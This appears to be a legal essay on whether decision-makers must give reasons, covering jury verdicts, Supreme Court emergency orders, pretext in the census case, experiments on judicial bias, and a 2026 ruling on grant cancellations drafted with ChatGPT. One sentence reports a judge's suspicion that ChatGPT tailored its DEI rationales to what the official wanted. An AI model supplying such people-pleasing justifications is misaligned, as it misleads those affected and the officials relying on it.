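Juries have much more freedom not to explain their decisions, even though they can send people to prison. In 2003 Richard Taxquet went on trial in Liège with seven other people for murdering a prominent politician and trying to murder the man's partner. The trial lasted more than two months. The presiding judge then put 32 questions to the jury, including four about whether Taxquet was guilty of the murder and the attempted murder and whether each was premeditated. The jury answered yes to all four, and the court sentenced him to twenty years.

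In *Case of Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights confirmed that jurors need not give reasons. But the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict, so the judges asked whether anything else in the trial had made that possible. The safeguards they mentioned were guidance from the presiding judge on the law or the evidence, precise questions to the jury, and an appeal.

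In an earlier French case, precise questions had made up for the jury's not giving reasons. The jury that tried Maurice Papon, an official in wartime France, answered 768 questions, and a reader could follow the verdict from the answers. The jury in Taxquet's case answered four questions about him, which were worded the same way for every defendant and mentioned no particular act of his. The indictment didn't identify the evidence against him, and he could appeal only on points of law. He couldn't tell what part the jury thought he had played, or whether it had believed an anonymous informer who had accused him. The Strasbourg judges found that his trial had been unfair.

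Questions that a judge writes in advance can therefore serve some of the purposes of reasons, without requiring twelve jurors to agree on a written explanation. They are less effective at exposing bad reasoning, because if jurors answer yes to "Did he supply the gun?", the defendant learns what they believed but not why.

In a separate opinion attached to the European Court of Human Rights judgment, Judge Sverre Erik Jebens wrote that a duty to give reasons would undermine the existence of the jury system. The Solicitors Journal's *Quixotic endeavours* adds that letting juries withhold their reasons makes verdicts final and spares untrained jurors from drafting "appeal-proof decisions".

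The drafting problem is real, but Jebens's prediction looks too strong. He noted that Belgium had responded to an earlier ruling in Taxquet's favour by requiring its jury courts to state the main reasons for a conviction. In a Spanish case that the Strasbourg judges discussed, the judgment listed the facts the jury considered proven. The argument continued after Belgium's reform. In *Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016), seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights dissented because the jury had not explained why it found a woman guilty and criminally responsible.

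### Emergency orders in the US Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court explains its decisions at length in the fifty to eighty cases it hears in full each year. It often says little when it rules on an emergency application, which is usually a request for a stay, a pause of a lower court's order while an appeal continues. The parties file short briefs, and the justices seldom hear oral argument.

By one count in the Congressional Research Service's *The "Interim Docket" or "Shadow Docket"* (2026), the second Trump administration filed 30 emergency applications with the Supreme Court between 20 January and 6 November 2025, while the Biden administration filed 19 in four years. The Court granted 24 of the 30, and two were still pending. *A Troubling Milestone* (Morales 2026) reports that in the term that ended in October 2025, the Court for the first time decided more cases through such orders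 than after oral argument. Some observers quoted by the Congressional Research Service think the Court now explains these orders more often than it used to.

These orders are supposed to be temporary, but one can settle a dispute in practice if an election or an execution takes place before the appeal ends. In July 2025 the majority gave no reasons for a stay that let the government continue dismantling the Department of Education.

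Other orders give a few sentences of explanation. In May 2025, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Court let the president remove members of two independent agencies while they challenged their dismissals. It said briefly that keeping them in office carried the greater risk of harm. The president had also dismissed members of a third agency, which deals with product safety. A trial judge and an appeals court found their case different from *Wilcox*, on grounds that the law professor Steve Vladeck, a critic of the Court's practice, considers plausible (Vladeck (2025), *169. Emergency Orders as Precedents*).

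In *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court said that its earlier interim order in *Wilcox* "squarely controlled" the case. It explained that its interim orders do not finally decide the law, but they "inform" how judges should use their discretion in similar cases. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that the majority's only basis for this order was another order it had barely explained, and that next time it would have two to cite.

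### How can a judge follow an order without a ratio?

A month later, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025), Justice Neil Gorsuch accused lower courts of defying the Supreme Court. The case concerned research grants that the government had cancelled. In an earlier emergency order, the Court had said that claims for grant money probably belonged in a special court for contract claims, but a trial judge ruled on such claims anyway. Gorsuch wrote that the reasoning of an interim order, its ratio decidendi, binds lower courts.

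He had a fair point about that order, because it contained a few sentences of reasoning that a judge could apply. His argument doesn't help a judge who has only a result.

The appeals court for Maryland and nearby states faced this problem in April 2026. A trial judge had limited the access of DOGE, a government cost-cutting team, to Social Security records, and the Supreme Court had stayed that order in June 2025. The Supreme Court listed the four factors that courts consider before granting a stay and said that, "after review", they favoured the government.

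The government had offered three different grounds: that the plaintiffs had no standing (no right to bring the case), that the agency had taken no final action for a court to review, and that the access was lawful. The appeals court then held that the plaintiffs did have standing, as Vladeck (2026) points out in *220. Ideology and Shadow Docket Precedent*. That holding contradicted the justices only if they had granted the stay for lack of standing, and nobody outside the Supreme Court can tell whether they did.

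The appeals court lifted the trial judge's order, partly because of the stay, and its judges disagreed about how far the stay bound them. Judge Julius Richardson and five colleagues thought such orders bind lower courts in similar cases at the same early stage. Judge James Wynn, dissenting, replied that an order without reasoning "extends no further than its result". Judge Robert King added that the government had since corrected several false statements to the trial judge, so the facts were no longer those the justices had considered.

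Wynn's view fits the a fortiori model of precedent, in which a decision without reasons controls only cases at least as strong for the side that won. Under that model, the stay did not settle the appeal if the corrections weakened the government's case. Richardson's rule is simpler to state, but a judge can't identify a "like" case without knowing which features mattered in the earlier case.

Judge Harvie Wilkinson defended the Supreme Court's use of stays on practical grounds. He argued that when lower courts are reaching chaotic results, a stay at least holds matters in place and brings some uniformity, provided that the justices use it sparingly. This is a good reason to act quickly but a weaker reason to leave the stay unexplained, since judges will apply the law more uniformly if they know what the justices objected to.

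*A Response to The Foreshadow Docket* (McFadden and Kapoor, 2026) discusses Professor Huang's proposal that the weight a lower court gives these emergency orders should depend on what it is deciding. A judge making a final ruling would follow existing precedent and need not guess at the current justices' views, but a judge deciding whether to grant a stay should not ignore a stay in a parallel case. McFadden and Kapoor reply that courts already treat emergency orders as precedents in practice. The Washington Times (2025) reported that ten of the twelve judges who spoke to NBC News called the lack of explanation a problem, although twelve judges willing to be interviewed may not be typical.

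### The case for saying nothing

The argument that explanations take too much time is strongest where cases are numerous and easy. If the Dutch judges had spent half an hour explaining each of their summary dismissals, that would have taken about 1,200 hours a year, less than one full-time lawyer works. The actual total would be higher, since judges have to check and agree on the words. But if they really examine every appeal in full, as they say, they have already done most of the work. Leaving out reasons also shifts some of the work to other people. The appeals judges in the Social Security case had to work out what a one-paragraph analysis meant.

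Urgency can justify a delay in giving reasons. A court that must act tonight to stop an execution can announce the result and publish its reasons next week. The Social Security appeal took another ten months, which was plenty of time to write a paragraph of reasons. The Supreme Court can also choose to take more time over an emergency application, as it did in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), where it heard oral argument and wrote a full opinion.

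Judges or jurors may agree on a result but not on the grounds for it, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. This makes a joint explanation hard for twelve jurors, who may all think a defendant guilty after believing different witnesses. Judges can explain themselves separately. In the research-grant case, four justices would have granted the whole stay and four would have refused all of it. Only Justice Amy Coney Barrett wanted to grant it in part, so her view decided the outcome, and she explained it in a short opinion.

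Barrett has also made the best argument for silence, which is that words written in haste may bind people later. In a 2025 speech she said full opinions at this stage risk a "lock-in effect" when the Court hears the case properly. The justices later avoided the reason given in *Shelley v. Kraemer*, which suggests she is right to worry. The law professor Daniel Epps, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Supreme Court Keeps Ruling in Trump's Favor, but Doesn't Say Why*, says that even a few sentences create precedent, but that unexplained orders expose the Court to suspicion.

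But leaving orders unexplained avoids this danger only if the orders bind very little. After *Boyle*, lower courts must give weight to such orders and supply the missing reasons themselves. Their guesses may be more careless than anything the justices would have written. The minimum from *Gondert* would suit the Social Security order. The justices could have named which of the three grounds they found likely to succeed and said that their view was provisional. A bill before Congress, the Shadow Docket Sunlight Act of 2025, would go further by requiring written reasons and a record of each justice's vote for many of these orders.

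### Which challenges survive?

Suppose the licensing officer sends Rosa a form with only the word "refused" on it. Some of the six kinds of challenge become almost impossible for her to make, and others become harder to prove.

| Kind of challenge | What Rosa can still do |
|---|---|
| False fact | Correct an error in the file, if she can see the file, but not show that the officer relied on it |
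| Irrelevant feature | Very little, unless many refusals together reveal a pattern |
| Ignored feature | Very little, because the officer can say that he considered everything |
| Conflict with an earlier decision | Compare her facts and result with another trader's, though the officer can choose a difference afterwards |
| Unanswered argument | Show at once that nobody answered it, which helps only if the law required an answer |
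| Stated reason that was not the operative one | Nothing, since the officer stated no reason; she can still look for outside evidence of a bad motive |

A lack of reasons does the least harm to a challenge that compares the decision with an earlier one, because the comparison needs only facts and outcomes. Gondert won by pointing to an argument the German court had not answered, but only because the law already required that court to respond. Taxquet suspected that the jury had relied on an unreliable informer, but had no way to find out.

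A full appeal would help Rosa more than any of these challenges, because magistrates who consider her application afresh don't need to know where the officer went wrong. But her right to appeal depends on the grounds for the refusal, so if the council doesn't give its grounds, she can't tell whether she has that right.

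## Are the stated reasons the real ones, and does stating them change the decision?

An official can write down a good reason without having acted on it. Suppose another town really did revoke Rosa's licence over food waste. The officer's letter then gives a sound ground for refusing her, but the officer may still have refused her to protect the other stallholders from her prices. Reviewers usually examine the ground in the letter, not the motive. Researchers have run experiments on judges to test whether their written reasons match their actual ones, and whether having to write reasons changes their decisions.

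### Why US courts rarely look behind the reasons

In the 1930s the Secretary of Agriculture set the fees that agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents sued, and their lawyers got permission to question him under oath about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court held that he should never have been questioned about this. Nobody may question a judge this way about a judgment, and the justices thought officials deserved the same respect.

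American judges apply a presumption of regularity, meaning they assume that officials did their jobs properly. They normally consider only the explanation an agency gave at the time and the record behind it. In 1971, in a case about a highway through a park in Memphis, the Supreme Court left some room to question officials if challengers made a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". An unstated motive doesn't meet that standard by itself, because an agency with one good reason may also have had others, usually including political ones.

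### The citizenship question

The Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is the notable exception. In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department wanted the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits racial discrimination in voting. Experts at the Census Bureau had advised him to use existing government records instead. They predicted that the question would reduce the response rate among noncitizen households by 5.1%.

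Ross's decision passed the ordinary test. A majority of the justices found that he had weighed the evidence and chosen between reasonable options, and that his decision was "reasonable and reasonably explained". In most cases that would have been enough to uphold it.

But soon after New York and others sued, Ross had filed an extra memo disclosing that he had been considering the question for some time and that his own department had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The trial judge ordered the government to complete its record, and it produced more than 12,000 pages of internal documents. They showed that Ross had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, with no hint that voting rights had anything to do with it. His director of policy didn't know why Ross wanted the question, but thought his job was to "find the best rationale".

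The director sought a request from the Department of Homeland Security and then from the office that runs the immigration courts. Neither enforces the Voting Rights Act, and neither made one. Ross himself eventually contacted the Attorney General. The Justice Department's letter of December 2017 drew heavily on contributions from Ross's staff, and when the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department declined.

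Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a different majority of five, found nothing improper in any single step, since cabinet secretaries often arrive with a policy in mind and then look for legal support. But he concluded from the evidence as a whole that the only reason Ross had given "seems to have been contrived", and added that judges are "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". The Supreme Court sent the decision back without holding that a citizenship question was unlawful. Ross could have tried again with another explanation, but the forms were due at the printer and the administration gave up.

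Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two colleagues, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted that an adequate reason was sincere. In his view, the documents proved at most that Ross wanted the question before he found this argument for it, not that he disbelieved the argument or that it played no part in his decision. Thomas also offered an innocent explanation for the Justice Department's refusal to meet the Census Bureau's staff, who he said only wanted to talk the department out of its request. He predicted that opponents of every major policy would now allege pretext and demand the files.

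Thomas is right that people often find good arguments late for things they already want. Roberts's conclusion depends on the whole sequence, especially the search for any agency willing to make the request. His ruling offers most challengers little help, because few will ever see 12,000 pages of internal documents. The challengers in this case might never have got them if Ross had not filed the extra memo.

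### What American judges left out of their reasons

Researchers, unlike a reviewing court, can give the same case to many deciders, change one fact, and see whether the results change. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real war-crimes case. The real defendant, Momčilo Perišić, had been the highest-ranking officer in the Yugoslav army and had supported Bosnian Serb forces that attacked civilians. The legal issue was whether someone can be guilty of aiding a crime if he did not specifically direct his help towards it.

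Posner and Saran, who later gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, describe the design most fully in *Judge AI* (2026). The 31 judges received agreed facts, arguments from both sides, the trial judgment, the statute and one earlier appeal decision. About half received a decision that supported the conviction, and the rest received one that supported overturning it.

The researchers also varied the defendant. Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. Others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Both men had done the same things during the war, and their attitudes afterwards had no legal bearing on whether they had aided a crime.

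The judges upheld Vuković's conviction more often than Horvat's by 45 percentage points, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. Among judges whose precedent supported conviction, all of those who got Vuković's case upheld his conviction, compared with 40% of those who got Horvat's. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but never mentioned what kind of man the defendant was.

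This doesn't show that the judges lied, since many may not have noticed that they were reacting to the man. Readers could detect the influence only by comparing the groups, not from one judge's reasons, because a judge who upheld Vuković's conviction might have upheld Horvat's too. A person in Rosa's position has only one letter, and an honest officer who disliked her without noticing it might write the same letter as an officer who didn't dislike her.

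The experiment divided only 31 judges among four combinations of defendant and precedent. Oddly, judges upheld Horvat's conviction more often when the precedent pointed towards overturning it. Posner and Saran add that a judge could arguably treat remorse as a clue to what the defendant intended during the war, which would make it relevant after all.

### Later experiments found less sympathy

The same project then recruited judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany and India. *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) reports on 299 judges, including the Americans. They upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction only nine percentage points more often than the sympathetic one's. If the defendant made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. The American judges pulled the average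 up, so the gap among the other judges must have been smaller.

The precedent again had little effect. Outside the United States, some judges received a disguised version of the appeal ruling in Perišić's own case, about as close a precedent as possible. They upheld the conviction only six percentage points less often than judges whose precedent supported it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons, the difference was eleven points, which is also weak evidence of an effect. An example prison sentence in the instructions had a clearer influence. Judges who saw an example of 40 years tended to choose longer sentences than those who saw one of 10 years.

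Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a more ordinary case, a car accident. They registered their plan in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the analysis with the most favorable results afterwards. They found no sign that sympathy affected the judges' decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did.

The sympathy effect is therefore less secure than the original experiment suggested. The weak effect of the law has appeared more consistently, and it is arguably more troubling for anyone who relies on written reasons, since those consist largely of law. But Spamann and colleagues point out that courts plainly follow precedents that settle a question, as every US court has followed the 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage. Their results apply to disputes where the earlier cases are not directly on point, which would usually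 include an argument over the word "suitable".

These findings might not carry over to people who aren't judges. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) describes the same test on 91 students at elite US law schools. The students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as did GPT-4o, while the judges did the opposite.

### Precedents that judges used but didn't mention

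The Chinese judges in the project concealed the influence of precedent, though it is a respectable influence. China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, apart from a small set of official "Guiding Cases" (92 by the end of 2017). In surveys, most Chinese judges had reported that precedent played at most a marginal part in their work.

Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, separately analysed 48 Chinese judges. Of the judges who received a precedent strongly favouring the defendant, 60% overturned his conviction, compared with 14% and 18% in the groups that received the other two precedents. On average, the judges spent 13% of their time reading the precedent and 4% reading the statute, but only 29% mentioned the precedent in their reasons.

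The groups were small, but the difference between them was large. These judges had learned what a Chinese judgment may contain and wrote accordingly; they had nothing shameful to hide. The losing side is still worse off, because its lawyer can't distinguish a precedent without knowing that the judge relied on it. A rule about which reasons officials may cite can make their stated reasons less truthful.

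Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, ran experiments on serving Chinese judges to study how they justify decisions influenced by legally irrelevant facts. The researchers first confirmed that such facts could affect the outcome. In their written reasons, the judges then supported the outcome by reading legal standards more strictly or loosely, finding that a law did or did not apply, reaching different conclusions about causation and foreseeability, and drawing different inferences from the same facts.

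An officer who wanted to refuse Rosa could read "suitable" strictly, predict that hot food will cause litter, and treat her six clean years as luck. An officer who wanted to license her could do the reverse. Both would be using normal legal reasoning, and either officer's letter might survive every challenge she could bring from the text alone.

### Writing the reasons before deciding

Judges sometimes find that a ruling they had settled on "won't write", meaning they can't justify it convincingly and have to change their minds. The American judge Richard Posner wrote that reasoning that seemed sound in the head may look half-baked on paper. Writing can have this effect only while the decision is still open. In the war-crimes experiment, the judges wrote their reasons after reaching a verdict.

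*Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018) tested whether the order matters. An earlier version, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu 2016), describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 145 judges on training courses in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. They read about a case in which three men robbed a Ms Long in her car. She drove after their motorcycle to get her money back, hit it, and injured one of the robbers so badly that he later died. The judges had to decide whether this was lawful self-defence or manslaughter, and to choose a sentence.

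Half of the judges also learned that Ms Long was a government official and that the stolen money was a bribe she had solicited that day. Another court would deal with the bribe, so it should have made no difference. Some judges decided immediately, some wrote their reasons first, and some had to wait a minute before they could answer. Their average sentences, in years, were:

| Procedure | Judge knew about the bribe | Judge did not know | Difference |
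|---|---|---|---|
| Decide immediately | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Write reasons first | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Wait a minute first | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

Writing reasons first removed about three-quarters of the bias, and so did the pause. Liu used a second case, about a worker who stole from his colleagues, to test whether slowing down simply makes judges ignore details. Some judges learned that the worker had recently finished a prison term for another theft, which Chinese law treats as a ground for a longer sentence. They added roughly a year under all three procedures, so writing and waiting did not make them overlook a relevant fact.

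The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. Each group had only about 24 judges, and the statistical test of whether writing narrowed the difference gave a borderline result. The result for the pause was slightly weaker. The pause also made almost no difference to the verdicts. Judges who knew about the bribe were about 15 percentage points more likely to convict Ms Long when they decided immediately, and 14 points more likely after a minute's wait. The difference disappeared when judges wrote reasons first.

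If most of this benefit comes from the pause, a licensing office could get much of it by making officers wait a minute, without requiring them to give reasons. But a pause gives Rosa nothing to read or dispute. The case for written reasons is stronger when it includes what they do for other people as well as how they affect the writer.

The published article added an experiment in which someone other than the judge wrote the reasons, much as law clerks draft opinions for American judges. Delegating the writing made the bias worse. This is one result from one researcher, but it fits the idea that writing reasons improves the judgment of the person who writes them. An officer who decides in thirty seconds and asks an assistant to draft the letter may send Rosa excellent reasons that had no chance to change the decision.

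Liu also compared judges who wrote reasons before their verdict with judges who wrote them afterwards. In the case they decided, a poor man had knocked someone down while rushing his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle, and the law required him to pay the victim's full losses. Of the judges who wrote their reasons first, 24 of 37 ordered full payment, compared with 14 of the 44 who gave their verdict first. In another test, telling judges that law students would discuss their anonymous decisions made no detectable difference. But that is mild pressure, since real judges put their names to their judgments.

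In the motorcycle case, writing first also made judges apply the rule more strictly to a man many people would want to spare. Whether that is an improvement depends on the rule, whereas a smaller bribery effect can be called an improvement without much argument. Katz and Zamir noted that earlier research had dealt with bias and had not tested cases where a formal rule conflicts with fairness. They designed four experiments to test whether giving reasons affects people's willingness to depart from the rule in such cases, and whether one departure influences the next, easier case.

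### Reasons don't correct every bias

In *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, the broadest test of this kind, Chen and Libgober (2023) asked a nationally representative sample of ordinary citizens, rather than officials, to judge public policies. Some people had to give reasons, some had to work through costs and benefits in numbers, and some did both. The study measured three biases: favouring a policy because one's own party proposed it, reacting differently to the same outcome when it is described as a loss instead of a gain, and paying too little attention to the size of a policy's effects.

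Giving reasons helped people pay attention to the size of the effects but did almost nothing to reduce party loyalty. The numerical exercise did reduce party loyalty, apparently even when people did the sums badly. The loss-or-gain bias shrank mainly when people both gave reasons and worked through the numbers. Neither party loyalty nor this bias disappeared under any procedure.

Chen and Libgober suggest that a procedure helps only if it disrupts the mental process behind a particular bias. A loyal party member can usually think of arguments for the party's policy, so asking for them disrupts that process very little. Asking for a numerical estimate of the costs disrupts it more. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments don't establish it, and experienced regulators may behave differently from the public.

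Expertise may not help much either. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of moral puzzles swayed professional philosophers even when they were asked to reflect first. Psychologists have also found that explaining a choice can make people worse at aesthetic judgments, or less happy with what they choose. Liu thinks this hardly matters for judges, whose work is mostly analytical. It may matter more for the food inspector who can tell that a stall will become dirty but can't explain how. If required to give written reasons, the inspector might drop a reliable hunch in favour of something easier to put in writing.

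These experiments support a modest version of what judges believe about reason-giving. Writing reasons before deciding probably reduces some emotional bias in some cases. Nobody has shown that writing reasons reduces this bias when the writer has already decided, and it seems to do little to counter loyalty to one's own side.

### Is a sound reason enough if it wasn't the motive?

Suppose Rosa gets hold of an email proving that the officer refused her in order to please the other stallholders. The waste was real, and a conscientious officer could lawfully have refused her because of it. Should the refusal stand?

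One view is that the refusal should stand, because reviewers exist to keep officials within the law and the law allowed this one. The waste counts against Rosa whether or not the officer cared about it. Thomas argued similarly in the census case that the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to examine an agency's findings and conclusions but does not instruct them to look for pretext. Motives are also mixed and hard to prove, and the members of a panel may not share one. Three councillors might each vote to refuse Rosa for a different private reason and agree only on the letter explaining the refusal.

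The experiments give this view some support. If judges don't notice that a defendant's manner has influenced them, a demand for sincerity won't reveal it, because they are already sincere. A court that punished pretext would catch an officer who sent a careless email but miss one with an unconscious prejudice. It might be better to examine the stated grounds rigorously than to try to infer motives.

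Against this, Roberts wrote that reviewing courts need "genuine justifications" that they and the public can scrutinise, and that accepting contrived ones would defeat the purpose of requiring any. In the census case, people spent months debating how best to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The trial judge concluded that Ross's actual reasons were unknown and had nothing to do with that Act, so nobody could debate them. Rosa has the same problem. Proving that her waste-collection contract works perfectly won't help her, because the officer was never worried about waste. Meanwhile, nobody asks whether a council may use its licensing power to protect existing traders from competition.

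A pretext also makes decisions less consistent. Schauer argues that giving a reason commits the decider in later cases, but he assumes that the decider sincerely accepts the reason. If the officer doesn't care about waste, Tom may get a licence despite a worse record, as long as he sells socks and doesn't threaten anyone's prices.

Defenders of the public-grounds view can reasonably reply that Rosa can hold the officer to the stated reason, sincere or not, and the officer will have to refuse Tom as well or explain the difference. An insincere officer may therefore behave much like an honest one. But this works only if Rosa can find out about Tom and the officer can't easily produce a new distinction each time. The techniques that Liu and Li catalogued suggest that trained lawyers, at least, can easily produce such distinctions.

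The best argument against accepting the substitute reason is that the officer was free to choose. The waste allowed the officer to refuse Rosa, but if nobody had complained about her prices, the same officer might have looked at six clean inspections and said yes. A court that upholds the refusal because of the waste is therefore making a judgment that the law left to the officer and that the officer never made. The Chenery rule, which bars courts from upholding a decision on reasons the agency didn't give, rests on the same concern. Rosa's case differs because the officer did give the waste as the reason, though it wasn't the real one.

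In some cases where a hidden motive is itself illegal, US courts already consider what an official would have done without it. In 1977 the Supreme Court considered a Chicago suburb's refusal to rezone land for racially integrated housing. The Court said that if challengers proved that race was one motive, the suburb would have to show that it would have made the same decision without that motive. The challengers failed to prove it. This test allows for mixed motives and doesn't require a confession. Reviewers can look at how the official treated similar people when the suspect motive was absent, which is a rough version of what the experimenters did with Horvat and Vuković.

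Such comparisons require enough similar decisions. A town with two hundred stall licences may have enough, but a census happens only once every ten years, so the challengers had to rely on documents. Without either kind of evidence, a reviewer has little choice but to accept a sound stated reason. If there is strong evidence that the reason played no part in the decision, sending the decision back seems right. This remedy is modest because the officer can still refuse Rosa over the waste, but would have to consider her collection contract this time.

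## What does the law require when AI made or explained the decision?

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, museums and universities. One version of the cancellation letter told recipients that their grants no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities" and that the agency was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda. The letter didn't mention that officials had used ChatGPT to choose many of the grants and write reasons for cancelling them.

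Recipients learned the details only because they sued. Judge McMahon ruled for them on 7 May 2026 in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Her opinion gives an unusually full account of how officials came to rely on a chatbot for their reasons.

### Reasons in under 120 characters

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable for its connection with DEI and related subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two members of DOGE, the government's cost-cutting team, then took over. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or reviewed humanities projects before.

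Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from a spreadsheet and asked whether the project related "at all to DEI". The answer had to begin with yes or no and add an explanation, all in under 120 characters, or about twenty words. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither man read the grant applications.

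One grant supported a way of digitising flap books, which have paper parts that readers can lift, while preserving that effect. ChatGPT's rationale was that the project promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". Michael McDonald, the agency's acting head, whose name was on the letters, testified that this "mischaracterizes the grant". For another grant, ChatGPT's rationale was that digitising African-American newspapers from California "contributes to inclusivity by preserving and sharing underrepresented voices". McDonald didn't think that grant involved DEI either. He also testified that he had not known ChatGPT was used and did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel.

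McDonald had tried to save some grants. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding" where the rationale showed no DEI component. He added that the decision was Fox's either way. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice.

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox was looking for and supplied reasons to satisfy him. That is possible, but the wording of the question alone could explain the result. Almost any humanities project has something to do with a culture or a group of people, and the words "at all" meant that even a slight connection could justify a yes, although ChatGPT did sometimes answer no.

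### What the judge decided, and what she left undecided

McMahon first held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment, which bars the government from withdrawing a benefit because it dislikes a private speaker's viewpoint. She found that NEH grants pay for private expression, that DEI is a viewpoint, and that officials had cancelled 1,057 grants solely because they associated the grants with DEI. It made no difference whether a particular grant actually involved DEI. She also held that officials had unlawfully discriminated based on political association by cancelling grants because the Biden administration had awarded them.

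She also found that officials had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by using race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to choose which grants to cancel. Two grants for discussions about war illustrate this. One concerned the experiences of Chinese American veterans, and ChatGPT answered yes because the project would recognise their contributions. The other brought together veterans, serving soldiers and civilians in West Texas to discuss war literature, and ChatGPT answered no, explaining that the project "focuses on veterans". Someone who saw only one of these answers could not have shown that ethnicity made the difference.

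Finally, McMahon held that DOGE had no statutory authority to select or cancel NEH grants, because Congress gave the power over funding to the agency's chairperson. McDonald testified that he was "the final decider", but he could not explain why some grants survived when similar ones were canceled. McMahon concluded that he had only lent his name to letters DOGE wrote and sent.

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon answered that Fox had chosen the tool, written the question and copied the answers into his spreadsheets. The government could not identify a single grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with a DEI rationale. She held that AI output becomes the government's own "for constitutional purposes" when officials adopt it as part of an official action. This seems plainly right, since an official who copies a colleague's bad memo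 is also responsible for the result.

McMahon didn't decide whether the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious under the Administrative Procedure Act, though some press summaries report that she struck them down on that ground. The plaintiffs made that claim, but the Supreme Court's emergency orders on other cancelled grants had cast doubt on whether an ordinary federal court could hear it, and one group of plaintiffs conceded that the orders appeared to rule that out. Since the constitutional claims and the claim about DOGE's authority led to the same relief, she left the question until the Supreme Court rules on it fully. The confusion may come from her discussion of equal protection, where she applied a different test and called the link between the officials' criteria and their stated goals so weak as to be "arbitrary or irrational".

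The case therefore sets no precedent on whether a chatbot's twenty-word rationale can satisfy *State Farm*, and it doesn't forbid agencies to use AI. The cancellations would have been unlawful even if Fox had written every rationale himself.

An earlier ruling in the case may be more useful to people challenging other AI-assisted decisions. The government first produced a record of 27 documents, none of which disclosed the use of AI. In December 2025 McMahon held that the record must include everything the decision-makers had considered, directly or indirectly. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which for the first time described the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. Without them, the recipients would have had to argue about the agency's priorities, much as the challengers in the census case would have had to argue about voting rights.

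McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellations but did not order it to pay the money immediately. She also left NEH free to end grants on lawful, individual grounds. The government appealed on 6 July 2026. According to ACLS, the federation of scholarly societies that brought one of the two lawsuits, the government must comply with the ruling during the appeal. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* describes the appeal as a test of the equal-protection ruling in particular.

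### Must a person think about an AI-drafted regulation?

An agency can also ask an AI system to draft a general rule and its explanation. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation, whose safety agency lost *State Farm*, planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, reportedly told staff "We want good enough" and said they didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one.

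Some scholars would judge such a rule by its stated reasons alone. If the explanation deals with the evidence, the alternatives and the main objections, they argue, a court need not ask who or what drafted it. Existing law gives this view a good deal of support, since *Chenery* limits courts to the grounds an agency stated and *Morgan*, the stockyards case, normally stops challengers from questioning officials. Agencies have also long used outside help. Bridget Dooling and Rachel Potter found in *Contractors in Rulemaking* (2022) that private firms already do many kinds of work on federal regulations.

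Cary Coglianese and David Lehr reached a similarly relaxed conclusion about an earlier kind of AI in *Regulating by Robot* (2017). They thought agencies could use machine learning within existing administrative law if they explained what an algorithm was for and showed that it worked. However, they were writing about systems that make predictions. An official can check a prediction about unsafe lorries against later crashes, but needs judgment to check a paragraph that explains why one policy is better than another.

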